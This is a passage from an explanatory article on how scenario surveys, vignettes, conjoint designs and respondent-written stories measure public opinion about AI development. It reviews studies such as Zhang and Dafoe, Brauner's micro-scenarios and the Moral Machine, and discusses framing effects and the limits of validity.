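# Using generated scenarios to measure public opinion on AI development: methods, framing effects and limits of validity

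## What scenario surveys are and how they work

In a scenario survey, people judge a scenario, which is a description of a particular situation, instead of giving their view of a topic. In surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), the scenario usually describes a possible future, such as one where AI systems do most office work by 2040 or governments agree to stop the training of the largest models. Respondents read the scenario, or build it themselves on a website, and then rate it, choose between it and an alternative, or estimate its probability. A vignette is a short scenario, often one to a few sentences, used as the item in a survey question. A generated scenario is produced by a procedure, such as combining features at random, using a visitor's own answers or running a language model, so different respondents may see different text. Elicitation is the procedure that turns a belief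 or preference into a recorded answer.

University researchers, campaign groups and hobbyists all run surveys of this kind, and people cite the results as evidence of what the public wants from AI. The strength of that evidence depends on choices that rarely appear next to the headline figure, such as who wrote the scenario and where the slider started.

### Why researchers describe a future

The simpler method is to ask people directly what they think of AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) explain why the answers are hard to interpret. AI "is not just one thing". Researchers have asked about chatbots, whole sectors such as medicine, and AI in general, and even experts disagree about what counts as AI. The technology also changes between surveys. Few researchers have tested whether their questions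 measure what they are supposed to, so two polls on "trust in AI" may measure different things.

Respondents take "AI" to mean whatever they have in mind. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology AI first brings to mind (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, while search engines got 3%. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted them into 20 groups. "Tool" and "brain" tied as the largest groups, and no group held more than about a tenth of the total. Over those months, comparisons with a computer became rarer and comparisons with a teacher or a friend more common, so the meaning of "AI" was changing while people were answering questions about it.

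Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran an early test of the problem in a survey of 2,000 US adults, reported in the chapter *General attitudes toward AI*. They listed ten applications, all of which use AI or machine learning, and asked some of the respondents which ones use AI. Of these, 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri and 56% picked driverless cars, but only 36% picked Google Search and 29% Google Translate. Zhang and Dafoe suggest the "AI effect" as a possible explanation, meaning that people stop counting an application as AI once it becomes commonplace. They also suggest that some people weren't paying attention. Among respondents who were asked about "robotics" instead of "AI", only 62% picked "social robots".

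A second reason to describe a future is that few people have a settled view of something they have never imagined, yet many will answer questions about it anyway. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about invented or obscure laws, including a "Public Affairs Act of 1975" that never existed. Between 20% and 40% gave an opinion, according to The Huffington Post, which repeated the experiment with the pollster YouGov. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also judge policies that did not exist. However, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues suggest that people who work out a meaning for an unfamiliar topic may be giving a valid opinion about something more general. For example, someone who has never thought about superintelligence can still have a considered distrust of technology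 companies.

Vignettes give every respondent the same context, which makes the answers comparable; the health study *Measuring young adolescent perceptions of relationships* gives this as a main reason for using them. They also replace abstract values with a concrete case. But they do not uncover existing opinions. In the experiments of *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, people who knew little about the USA Patriot Act looked for cues in the question itself, and small changes in wording changed the results a great deal. A hundred-word scenario contains far more cues than a ten-word question. The better argument for scenarios is that the researcher at least knows what respondents were reacting to, and can change it to see how their answers change.

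### One question in six stages

Suppose a campaign group's website shows a paragraph about recent layoffs, followed by this scenario: "It is 2040. AI systems do most of the office work in your country. Taxes on the companies that own them pay every adult a monthly income." The site then asks visitors "How good or bad would this future be?" They answer with a slider that runs from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good) and starts at 50. Three thousand visitors answer, the average is 34, and the group announces that the public rejects the automation of office work.

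Someone at the group wrote the scenario and put two changes into it, the automation and the monthly income, so nobody can tell from a rating of 34 which of them visitors disliked. Visitors also could not rate a future that nobody in the office had thought of.

When visitors then answer the question, some will give a low rating because they don't believe the income would ever arrive, so they are judging how likely the scenario is rather than whether they like it. A score that mixes dislike with disbelief has little construct validity, which is the degree to which an answer measures the opinion it is said to measure.

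The answer control can also cause error through anchoring, in which a number or starting point already in view pulls a numerical answer toward it. A visitor who would have typed 20 into an empty box may drag the slider down from 50 and stop at 35. Zhang and Dafoe suspected something similar in their survey, which asked people to rate the chance of various global disasters on a scale with a middle option of 40–60%. The average answers implied that about eight of 15 disasters would strike within ten years, each seriously harming at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents may have gathered around the middle of the scale, and Zhang and Dafoe warn against taking the percentages literally. The group's page also has no "don't know" button. Dreksler and colleagues found that option in only 11% of the questions in AI SHARE, a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023.

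The surrounding text, here the paragraph on layoffs, can produce a framing effect. In the broad sense, this is any change in answers caused by how a question or scenario is presented. In the narrow sense, it is a change caused by presenting the same information as a gain or a loss, as when half the visitors read that AI will take one office job in ten and the other half read that nine in ten will survive. The layoffs paragraph is framing only in the broad sense, because it adds information. Zhang and Dafoe's survey also added information for some respondents, by warning them that an AI arms race between the US and China could end in catastrophic accidents. Two groups read this warning, each with a different quotation after it. According to Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix B*, 20% opposed increasing US investment in military AI when the quotation was Elon Musk's, about a third world war, compared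 with 13% when it was Stephen Hawking's, which ended with the good that AI could do. Among those who read no warning, 14% were opposed.

Most of the 3,000 visitors probably came through the group's own newsletter, and readers worried about AI are more likely to open an email about AI and jobs. This is self-selection, the distortion that arises when people who choose to answer differ from those who do not in the opinion being measured. The visitors form an opt-in sample, meaning people who volunteered for a survey or joined a paid panel. In a probability sample, by contrast, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. Recruiting 30,000 volunteers in the same way would only measure the opinion of newsletter readers more precisely. Academic studies are often not much stricter. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples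 and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

The last stage is to infer from an average of 34 that "the public rejects automation". This inference requires external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other people, other scenarios or real decisions. A visitor who gives the 2040 future a low mark may still hand half of today's work to a chatbot. Opinion can also change over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same questionnaire from about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decision-making rose from 23% to 30%. Two surveys cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, but they show that the 2022 figure was out of date by the summer of 2023.

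### Likelihood, value, worry and policy

The visitors who rated a future lower because they thought it improbable were confusing two of four separate judgements: how likely a future is, how good it would be, how worrying it is and what policy should follow. Mixing these up is the most common confusion in this kind of research. A person can consistently put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, think that advanced AI will probably turn out well, still worry a good deal, and want strict regulation, because a small chance of an enormous loss can justify both the worry and the regulation.

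Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents several questions about one future, "high-level machine intelligence", in which machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Their chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028. More respondents expected its long-run effect on humanity to be harmful (34%, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction") than good (27%), yet more supported developing it (31%) than opposed it (27%). Expected outcome and support had a correlation of 0.69, so the two answers share about half of their variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48), and a pollster who asks only one of the questions will often guess the other wrongly.

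Other researchers have also asked about these judgements separately. In a US poll in April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked separate questions about the chance of greater-than-human intelligence, expected harm and good, worry, and regulation and a pause in research. The questionnaire in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has one item on whether AI systems will match human doctors and another on whether the respondent would want to be treated by an AI system.

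Worry is the judgement that researchers measure least. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of survey questions on AI concern what people know or believe and 4% concern emotions. A low "good or bad" rating is a poor substitute for asking about worry. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites work by Schepman and Rodway in which the same person holds both positive and negative attitudes to AI. On a single scale from bad to good, someone who is both hopeful and afraid scores near 50, as does someone with no opinion.

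### How a split-ballot experiment isolates one choice

A split-ballot experiment can show whether the layoffs paragraph lowered the group's average, which a survey with only one version of the page cannot do. The researcher prepares two versions that differ in one respect, and a computer randomly assigns each respondent to one of them. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, attitude to AI and everything else, so any difference between their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the difference between the versions.

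Zhang and Dafoe's list of ten applications was an experiment of this type with four versions. Each respondent saw "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" in an otherwise identical question. Google Search qualified as AI for 35.6% of 493 people and as automation for 52.1% of 513, a difference of 16.5 percentage points. The standard error of such a difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

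where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. Here it comes to about 3.1 points if one ignores the survey weights. Twice that is roughly the 95% margin, so the gap is far too large to be luck. Ten applications mean ten chances of a false alarm, and to allow for this Zhang and Dafoe divided the usual 5% threshold by ten. The choice of term still mattered for nine of the ten applications, as Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix C* shows; the exception was social robots.

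In another experiment they tested three versions of a statement, that AI, robots, or AI and robots "require careful management". Between 81% and 85% agreed with each version, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. (The review by Dreksler and colleagues wrongly attributes this result to the question about applications.) Almost anyone would probably agree that a powerful technology needs careful management, whatever it is called. A change of wording that makes no difference in one question can therefore matter a lot in another, so it has to be tested in each.

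With 500 people per version and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between versions is about six points, so a split ballot will usually miss a real effect of three points. Halving that margin takes four times as many respondents. A split ballot also cannot establish which version is right. If the group's average were 34 with the layoffs paragraph and 45 without it, the paragraph would have lowered the average by 11 points, but that would not make 45 the public's true opinion.

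### From attitude polls to generated text

Surveys on AI began as general attitude polls. In the European Union's 2017 Eurobarometer, 88% agreed that robots and AI require careful management. In a US poll by Northeastern University and Gallup, published in 2018, 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on work and life over the next ten years and 23% expected a negative one. These figures total 100%, leaving no room for a neutral answer. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans whether they supported developing AI, and offered neutral and "don't know" options, 37% chose one of the two. The questions differed, but the contrast suggests that some of the earlier enthusiasm came from the answer choices. General polls continue, including Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), in which views lean negative.

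Scenario ratings came to AI from sociology and psychology, where researchers have used vignettes since the 1970s. Their main advance was to vary the features of a scenario systematically. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, a vignette experiment from outside the AI field, explains that varying each feature independently lets researchers estimate its effect separately from the others. This solves the problem created by the campaign group's bundling of automation and income. Baumann and colleagues asked their Swiss respondents to judge AI in seven decision-making scenarios, and acceptance fell significantly in four of them. One general question would have hidden this difference between scenarios. Other researchers use micro-scenarios, which are very short vignettes that each respondent rates in quick succession.

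More recently, researchers have moved from fixed questionnaires to interactive sites and to text written by language models. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) presents an interactive platform for comparing the views of AI influencers with those of the US public. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) used language models to interview respondents at the scale of an ordinary survey, and the conversations brought out arguments that a long standard questionnaire had missed. However, the answers are harder to compare because an interviewer that adapts to each person no longer gives everyone the same wording, and consistent wording was one of the main reasons for using vignettes.

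## Rating scenarios written or combined by researchers

A campaign group that shows every visitor the same scenario of the future learns only what visitors think of that scenario. To measure opinion about AI more broadly, researchers ask people to rate many short scenarios, which they either write themselves or create by having software combine features they have written.

### Seventy-one futures in one line each

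Philipp Brauner, a communication researcher at RWTH Aachen University, calls the first method micro-scenarios and explains how to use it in *Mapping acceptance* (2024). *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare the views of the German public with those of academic AI experts. The researchers wrote 71 endings to the phrase "In 10 years, AI ...", ranging from "carries out medical diagnoses" to "destroys humanity". Each respondent rated 15 of them, chosen at random, in about ten minutes.

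Respondents rated every statement on the same five six-point scales, each running between two opposites. They said how likely the development was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how harmful for society, how useful, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The scales had no midpoint, so respondents had to lean one way in every answer. The researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100. They dropped the question about harm to society because the answers almost duplicated those about personal risk. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same German respondents, reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two.

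The public sample came from an online panel. Of 1,354 people, 1,100 remained after the researchers removed incomplete, inattentive and very fast replies (the text and tables give this figure, but the abstract gives 1,110). The researchers recruited the 119 experts through their own contacts and by emailing recent authors. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

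| Average over all 71 futures | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +12.7 | +25.2 |
| Risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts thought the futures more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, but even their average value rating was slightly below zero. The public rated only 16 of the 71 futures positively, with "improves our health" highest (+23.8) and "is misused by criminals" lowest (−66.1). The two groups ranked the futures in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value ratings.

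A single rating can confuse dislike of a future with disbelief that it will happen. Asking about likelihood and value separately gives some evidence of how serious this problem is. Across the 71 futures, the public's average ratings on the two questions had a correlation of only 0.05, and people readily rated a future as both likely and bad.

### A trait of each person, a map of topics

The answers form a grid with a row for each respondent and a column for each future. The average along a row shows how risky or useful that respondent finds AI in general. Researchers can treat this average as a trait and relate it to other traits. In the German data, older people saw more risk (a correlation of 0.20) and people who felt better prepared to use AI saw more benefit (0.27). These scores are rough, because two people with identical opinions will score differently if one happens to be shown "decides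 about our death" and the other "is humorous".

Averaging each column gives a scenario's mean rating, and all 71 scenarios can then be plotted by risk and benefit. AI that creates valuable art is rated harmless and useless (risk −11, benefit −38). Medical diagnosis by AI is rated somewhat risky and clearly useful (+21 and +32). The public rates most scenarios as risky and tends to see the riskier ones as less useful.

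Both readings allow the same regression, a calculation that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

value = a + b × risk + c × benefit

Here b and c are the weights of risk and benefit, and a is the value of something that scores zero on both. A weight of −0.36 on risk means value falls by 3.6 points when risk rises by ten and benefit stays the same.

| Unit of analysis | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Variation in value explained |
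|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, public | −0.361 | 0.703 | 82% |
| Persons, experts | −0.195 | 0.623 | 55% |
| Futures, public | −0.504 | 0.710 | 96% |
| Futures, experts | −0.483 | 0.795 | 92% |

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does. The rows for persons support this, but in the rows for futures the two groups give risk almost the same weight, and experts differ only in giving benefit somewhat more. These results are compatible because the first set of rows compares people and the second compares futures. Experts who are more worried about AI than other experts value it only a little less, but when experts compare futures, they rate the riskier one lower by about as much as the public does.

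The paper's test of the difference is also weaker than it looks, because the combined regression doesn't let the weights differ between experts and others. It only adds a term for being an expert, which tests whether experts give a higher value at the same risk and benefit. The published standard errors allow a rough check by hand. Between persons, the gap in the weight of risk is 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.07, so it is probably real. Between futures, the gap is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.06, so there is no evidence of a difference there.

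The expert map is also imprecise. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so each scenario got about 25 ratings, whereas Brauner recommends at least 100. Given how much individual answers varied, the 95% margin of error for the experts' value score on a single scenario is roughly 24 points either way, compared with 7 for the public.

### Which outcomes people expect, and when

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked about only six outcomes but added a question about timing. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, first online and then on paper, and 1,026 replied. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each outcome. If they said yes, they chose one of six periods, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

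| Outcome | Expect it at all | Within 10 years | After more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 82.6% | 57.3% | 4.1% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | 3.7% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 33.9% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
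| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% | 5.4% |

Because the question specifies "very large", someone who expects AI to raise unemployment moderately has to answer no, so not all of the 59% who answered no are unconcerned about jobs. The abstract also says that people expected human-level AI to be more than 20 years away, but most Swedes said it would never come, and the median answer among those who expected it was 11 to 15 years.

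More people expected machines beyond human control than machines that match humans at every job. These answers can be consistent, since a superintelligence might still do some jobs worse than humans. But they suggest that respondents answered each question separately rather than from a single picture of the future.

Fors Connolly and colleagues then looked for types of respondent with latent class analysis. The method assumes that the population is a mixture of a few hidden groups. Each group has a size and, for every question, its own probability of a yes. Within a group, the answers to different questions are assumed to be unrelated. The probability of any set of answers is then

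P(y₁, …, y₅) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ pⱼₖ^yⱼ (1 − pⱼₖ)^(1−yⱼ),

where πₖ is the size of group k, pⱼₖ is that group's probability of saying yes to question j, and yⱼ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Software searches for the sizes and probabilities that best fit the real answers. The researchers used five of the six questions, leaving out the one about jobs because they considered it neither good nor bad news.

The researchers settled on three groups of respondents. Nearly all "Optimists" (47%) expected medical advances and 60% expected much better living standards, while few expected any of the harms. "Ambivalents" (42%) mostly expected medical advances too, but at least about two-thirds expected each of the three harms. "Skeptics" (11%) expected few of the benefits or harms.

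Respondents did not choose these labels, and a person's group can be uncertain. For example, someone who expects medical advances and a very large increase in unemployment, but none of the other three outcomes, has about a 60% chance of being an optimist, calculated from the published probabilities. The researchers put each respondent in the most probable group and treated that assignment as certain in later analyses, such as the one that linked higher education to optimism. The number of groups was also a judgement, because one standard measure of fit favoured three and another favoured four. The finding that nearly half of Swedes are AI optimists therefore depends on the model as well as on what respondents said.

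### Letting software combine the features

Brauner's statements, the Swedish outcomes and the campaign group's 2040 scenario are all fixed descriptions. In a factorial design, the researcher splits the scenario into features and gives each feature a few possible values, and software picks one value per feature at random for each respondent. A conjoint experiment works the same way but usually shows two random combinations side by side and asks which one the respondent prefers. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes an open-source platform for such experiments, in which the researcher enters features with two to four values each and the program generates the design.

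The campaign group from the first section could use a factorial design to separate automation from the monthly income. Suppose it shows each respondent one of four policies at random and asks for a yes or no. These invented figures are the shares who say yes:

| | Monthly income for every adult | No monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on office automation | 70% | 50% |
| No cap | 56% | 24% |

The income raises support by 20 points with a cap (70 − 50) and by 32 points without one (56 − 24). The average, 26 points, is the average marginal component effect of the income. In general, this effect is the change in the probability that people choose or support a scenario when one feature switches from a baseline value to another, averaged over the values of the other features. The cap's effect, calculated the same way, is (14 + 26) / 2 = 20 points. Because the features are assigned at random,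 as in a split-ballot experiment, these differences are effects of the features.

The average effect of the income is 26 points, but the income matters much more without a cap (32 points) than with one (20 points). The average also depends on how often each combination appears. If only a quarter of the policies shown included a cap, the average effect would be 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 32 = 29 points, even if nobody's opinion changed.

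### AI regulation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 members of online panels. The proposals varied in three features: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The table gives the average marginal component effects on a proposal's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

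| | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 | −1.6 | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

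Safety has by far the largest effect overall. When the pooled effects are added together, a proposal for international safety rules agreed by governments wins about 59% of its comparisons, and an innovation-focused national proposal from technology firms wins about 41%. Adding the effects is reasonable because Lundgren and Tallberg looked for combinations that people liked more or less than the sum of their parts and found hardly any.

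The paper's claim that citizens in all seven countries put safety first overstates the results. In China and India, the effect was too small to rule out chance in the main analysis. The pooled estimate of 12.5 is in practice a simple average of seven very different countries, and it would fall if countries were weighted by population.

The preference for government over firms looks fragile. Compared with the first topic in the questionnaire, it was 4.0 points larger for the second and 2.9 points larger for the third. Since the overall preference is only 2.9 points, it must have been about half a point for the first topic respondents saw. Either they worked out what they thought as they went along, or the repetition produced the opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the order of topics, so the order did not favour any topic, but this does not show whether the earlier or later answers better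 reflect what respondents think.

Other flaws affected the results less. Respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, regardless of its content, but each feature appeared equally often in both positions, so this tendency cancels out. About 39% failed a demanding attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Excluding these respondents made the measured preferences slightly stronger.

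The results cannot show how people would choose if more safety meant giving something up. "People's safety against AI harms" is an attractive phrase, much like the "careful management" that almost everyone endorsed in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. The researchers introduced each topic with both benefits and risks, but no proposal included a drawback of greater safety, such as a delayed medicine or slower wage growth. Adding such drawbacks as a fourth feature could have tested this.

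### The Moral Machine

The best-known use of randomly combined scenarios in AI is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups the car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results from about 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories.

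Each session had 13 dilemmas. In one, the program picked the characters entirely at random. The other 12 tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: women and men, young and old, fit and overweight, high and low social status, more and fewer lives, and humans and pets. The program filled the two sides with characters who differed on the contrast being tested. It then varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences, measured by average marginal component effects, were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

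This survey asked what a machine should decide in one situation, and did not measure where people want AI development to go. For scenario surveys, it mainly shows that researchers can build many scenarios from a small set of elements. It also shows a danger of forced choices. A visitor who thought a car should ignore social status could not say so directly, and could express that view only through choices that favored neither high nor low status on average over many dilemmas. The survey's reliance on volunteers is a separate problem.

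### Combinations that make no sense

Combining features at random can produce implausible scenarios. The Moral Machine, which asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare, identified some pedestrians as doctors, though a real car couldn't know this. Visitors accepted it as a puzzle, but a survey about AI's future can't rely on this as much. If software draws "AI does all paid work" and "unemployment is 4%" independently, some respondents will see both in the same scenario. They may ignore one feature, invent a story that reconciles the two, or stop taking the survey seriously, and researchers can't tell which from the recorded choice.

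Lundgren and Tallberg avoided the problem by using only three features, whose eight combinations could all exist. Their only restriction was that the two proposals in a pair could not be identical. More detailed futures need more restrictions, which limit what researchers can learn. If a monthly income may appear only in futures with mass automation, researchers can estimate its effect in those futures but not in others. If mass automation also never appears without the income, they cannot separate the effects of the two, which was the problem with the campaign group's original paragraph.

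Even among sensible combinations, some are more probable than others. Unless the researcher changes how often each combination is drawn, an average marginal component effect gives equal weight to a policy already before parliament and one that no government would consider. Researchers could calculate the effect twice, once with all combinations weighted equally and once with more weight on the realistic ones, and report both results. In the invented example above, the two results differed by three points.

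### Whether one question is enough

Brauner's method uses one question for each judgement, whereas psychologists often average the answers to several. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI development by averaging answers to three statements, one of which opposes regulation that slows development and is scored in reverse. A respondent who strongly agrees with all three therefore scores 5 out of 7 instead of 7.

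Single questions work well enough for comparing futures with one another. Careless answers are mostly random, and over 200 people rated each future in the German public sample, so much of the error from carelessness averages out. A respondent's 15 ratings together work roughly like a 15-item scale for describing that person. However, averaging cannot remove the error that arises when many people read a question in a way the researcher did not intend.

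The clearest case is "AI destroys humanity", which the German public gave a value of −43.4. That is slightly less negative than the value for AI that "decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations" (−45.5) and much less negative than the value for AI that "supervises our private life" (−50.6). This probably doesn't mean that people would prefer extinction to automated hiring. Perhaps many could not take the statement seriously and answered near the middle, even though they were told to assume it came true. A second question or a box for explanations would have helped to show what respondents meant. The experts gave the same statement −80.8. The text of *Perception Gaps* describes the public as more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, dividing society and considering humans a threat, but in the paper's table the experts are far more negative about all three.

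### Who wrote the list

The average rating across the 71 futures depends on which futures the researchers chose. Removing the ten that the German public liked least raises its average value from −20 to about −15. Replacing those ten with futures as popular as "improves our health" raises it to about −9. Brauner and colleagues accept this and say that the absolute scores are less informative than the differences between groups. They are right, because both groups rated the same list.

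The weights also depend on the list. In an earlier study that Brauner uses as an example, 193 people rated 20 medical technologies, from adhesive bandages to mRNA vaccines. The average value was +49. Benefit had a weight of 0.89 and risk −0.13, compared with 0.71 and −0.50 for the AI futures. Benefit counted for more than risk in both lists, but the gap was much larger for the medical technologies. Different respondents may explain part of this, but the medical list also included items that few people fear, such as bandages.

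A list of scenarios can create a relationship between risk and benefit. Writers tend to leave out futures that are neither useful nor dangerous because they are dull, so the harmless scenarios that remain are mostly useful ones. Risk and benefit will then seem negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the full range of possible futures. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and Brauner and colleagues name it as a possible problem in their own study.

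To make the list broad, the researchers started from expert workshops and earlier research, then used the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's division of society into economy, law, science, politics, religion and education to check that every area was covered. Religion is hard to find in the final list, though the statement that AI "is omniscient" might count. A larger gap is that every statement begins with "AI", so respondents could not rate a future in which a government halts the training of large models or voters decide who receives the profits. A campaign group would most want to ask about futures like these.

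Outside reviewers can catch some faults. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 Americans and had eight experts in responsible AI judge 24 scenarios, each written to illustrate a way that generative AI can fail. This checks whether a scenario illustrates what its writer intended, but not whether the set covers what the public worries about. Brauner's preferred remedy is to lay out the possible futures as a grid, for example by who controls the AI, which part of life it affects and how far it replaces people, and to write at least one scenario for every cell. This keeps scenarios from clustering by accident, although the researcher still chooses the grid. Alternatively, respondents can write the futures themselves.

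## Asking respondents to write the scenarios

Respondents who write the scenarios can raise subjects that a researcher's list leaves out. For example, one American who was asked about chatbots wrote a story in which they lead people to abandon religion, a subject that Brauner's 71 statements barely touch. Researchers still have a lot of influence, because they decide which technology respondents should imagine, how far ahead they should look and what a good answer contains, and then sort the texts into themes. Readers of the results are less likely to notice these decisions than a list of statements.

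The use of scenarios in computing research has grown quickly. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) found 59 computing papers that used them to explore future technologies. About two a year appeared until 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024.

### Judging a use of one's own

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed a questionnaire in which people invent a use for AI and then decide whether anyone should develop it. They recruited 295 US participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age groups, so the sample is diverse but does not match the US population.

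Participants first read about "Tech-X", which resembled the generative AI of the time. They said whether it should exist and listed tasks it could do. They then did the same for "Tech-X 10", a version five to ten years ahead with expert-level knowledge. They picked the task from their lists that AI would change most, and all the remaining questions were about that task.

Next, they described the benefits of using AI for the task, the harms if people misused it and the harms if it worked badly. They then imagined that AI was never used for the task, and described the harms and benefits of that. They rated the size of each effect on an eight-point scale. Finally, they said whether the use should be developed.

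| Question about the chosen use | Most common theme | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of developing it | Freeing people's time and effort | 52.5% |
| Harms from misuse | Social and psychological effects, such as manipulation | 35.3% |
| Harms from poor performance | Economic losses | 33.6% |
| Harms of not developing it | Limits on human potential | 32.9% |
| Benefits of not developing it | Human growth, such as less dependence on technology | 43.4% |

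Human potential appears in arguments both for and against AI. Some participants thought that going without AI would waste people's time, while others thought it would make people learn skills and rely on one another.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

At the start, 86.1% of participants said that Tech-X should exist and 85.4% said the same of Tech-X 10. At the end, 83% said that their chosen use should be developed. The first two questions are about a whole technology and the last is about a single use, so the slightly lower final figure does not necessarily mean that support fell after people had thought about the harms.

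The published percentages imply that 51 people rejected their chosen use, and that 28 of them had already said Tech-X should not exist. The other 23 accepted the technology but rejected the use, while another 13 people rejected the technology but accepted the use. So 36 of the 295 gave different answers to the two questions, although total rejections differed by only ten. To measure a change of opinion, the researchers would have to ask about the same use before and after the questions on harms and benefits.

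Mun and colleagues also used a regression to see which ratings predicted the final choice. The harm of not developing the use had the largest coefficient (0.27), compared with 0.16 for the benefit of developing it. They conclude that the answers about not developing a use are more closely related to the decision. The difference of 0.11 is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when the choice is weighted by the participant's confidence, which gives coefficients of 0.41 and 0.17.

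The order of the questions may also have contributed, since participants considered life without the technology just before they chose. The final question, as the paper summarises it, reminded them of "the harms of it not being developed" without mentioning the benefits. Mun and colleagues warn that wording and order could have affected the answers.

### Short stories about news and chatbots

Other researchers ask respondents for a whole story. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers in the European Union. Each wrote about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. The briefing explained what generative AI can do and where it fails, and defined a scenario as a short story with a setting, characters and a plot whose events lead to "some impact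 of interest". The same team used a similar briefing for *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), but the impacts could be good or bad.

| | News | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 156 in the EU | 135 in the US |
| Impacts requested | Negative | Any, on users or society |
| Quality criteria | Creative, specific, believable, plausible | Creative, believable, plausible |
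| Pay | £11, plus £2 for the best 10% | $9.75, plus $2 for the best 10% |
| Off-topic stories removed | 20 | 15 |
| Stories lost to suspected AI use | 17 | 14 |
| Stories analysed | 119 | 106 |

To discourage people from having a chatbot write the story, the researchers disabled pasting in both surveys. In the news study, they removed any story with at least two of four warning signs: a score of 50% or more from the AI-text detector GPTZero, less than 20 minutes of writing, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, and a style that reminded the researchers of ChatGPT. In the chatbot study, they contacted the 16 people whose stories GPTZero scored at 80% or more, and 14 withdrew. These checks can miss AI-written stories and can also remove stories people wrote themselves, such as those by someone who reads and writes fast.

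In the news stories, the most common concerns were worse journalism and economic damage, especially lost jobs. The chatbot stories were more mixed, with 47 of the 106 describing desirable effects on individuals and 40 describing undesirable ones. For society as a whole, 26 stories described undesirable effects and only five described desirable ones. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that people expect chatbots to help them personally but worry about the consequences for society.

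### How the briefing gets into the answers

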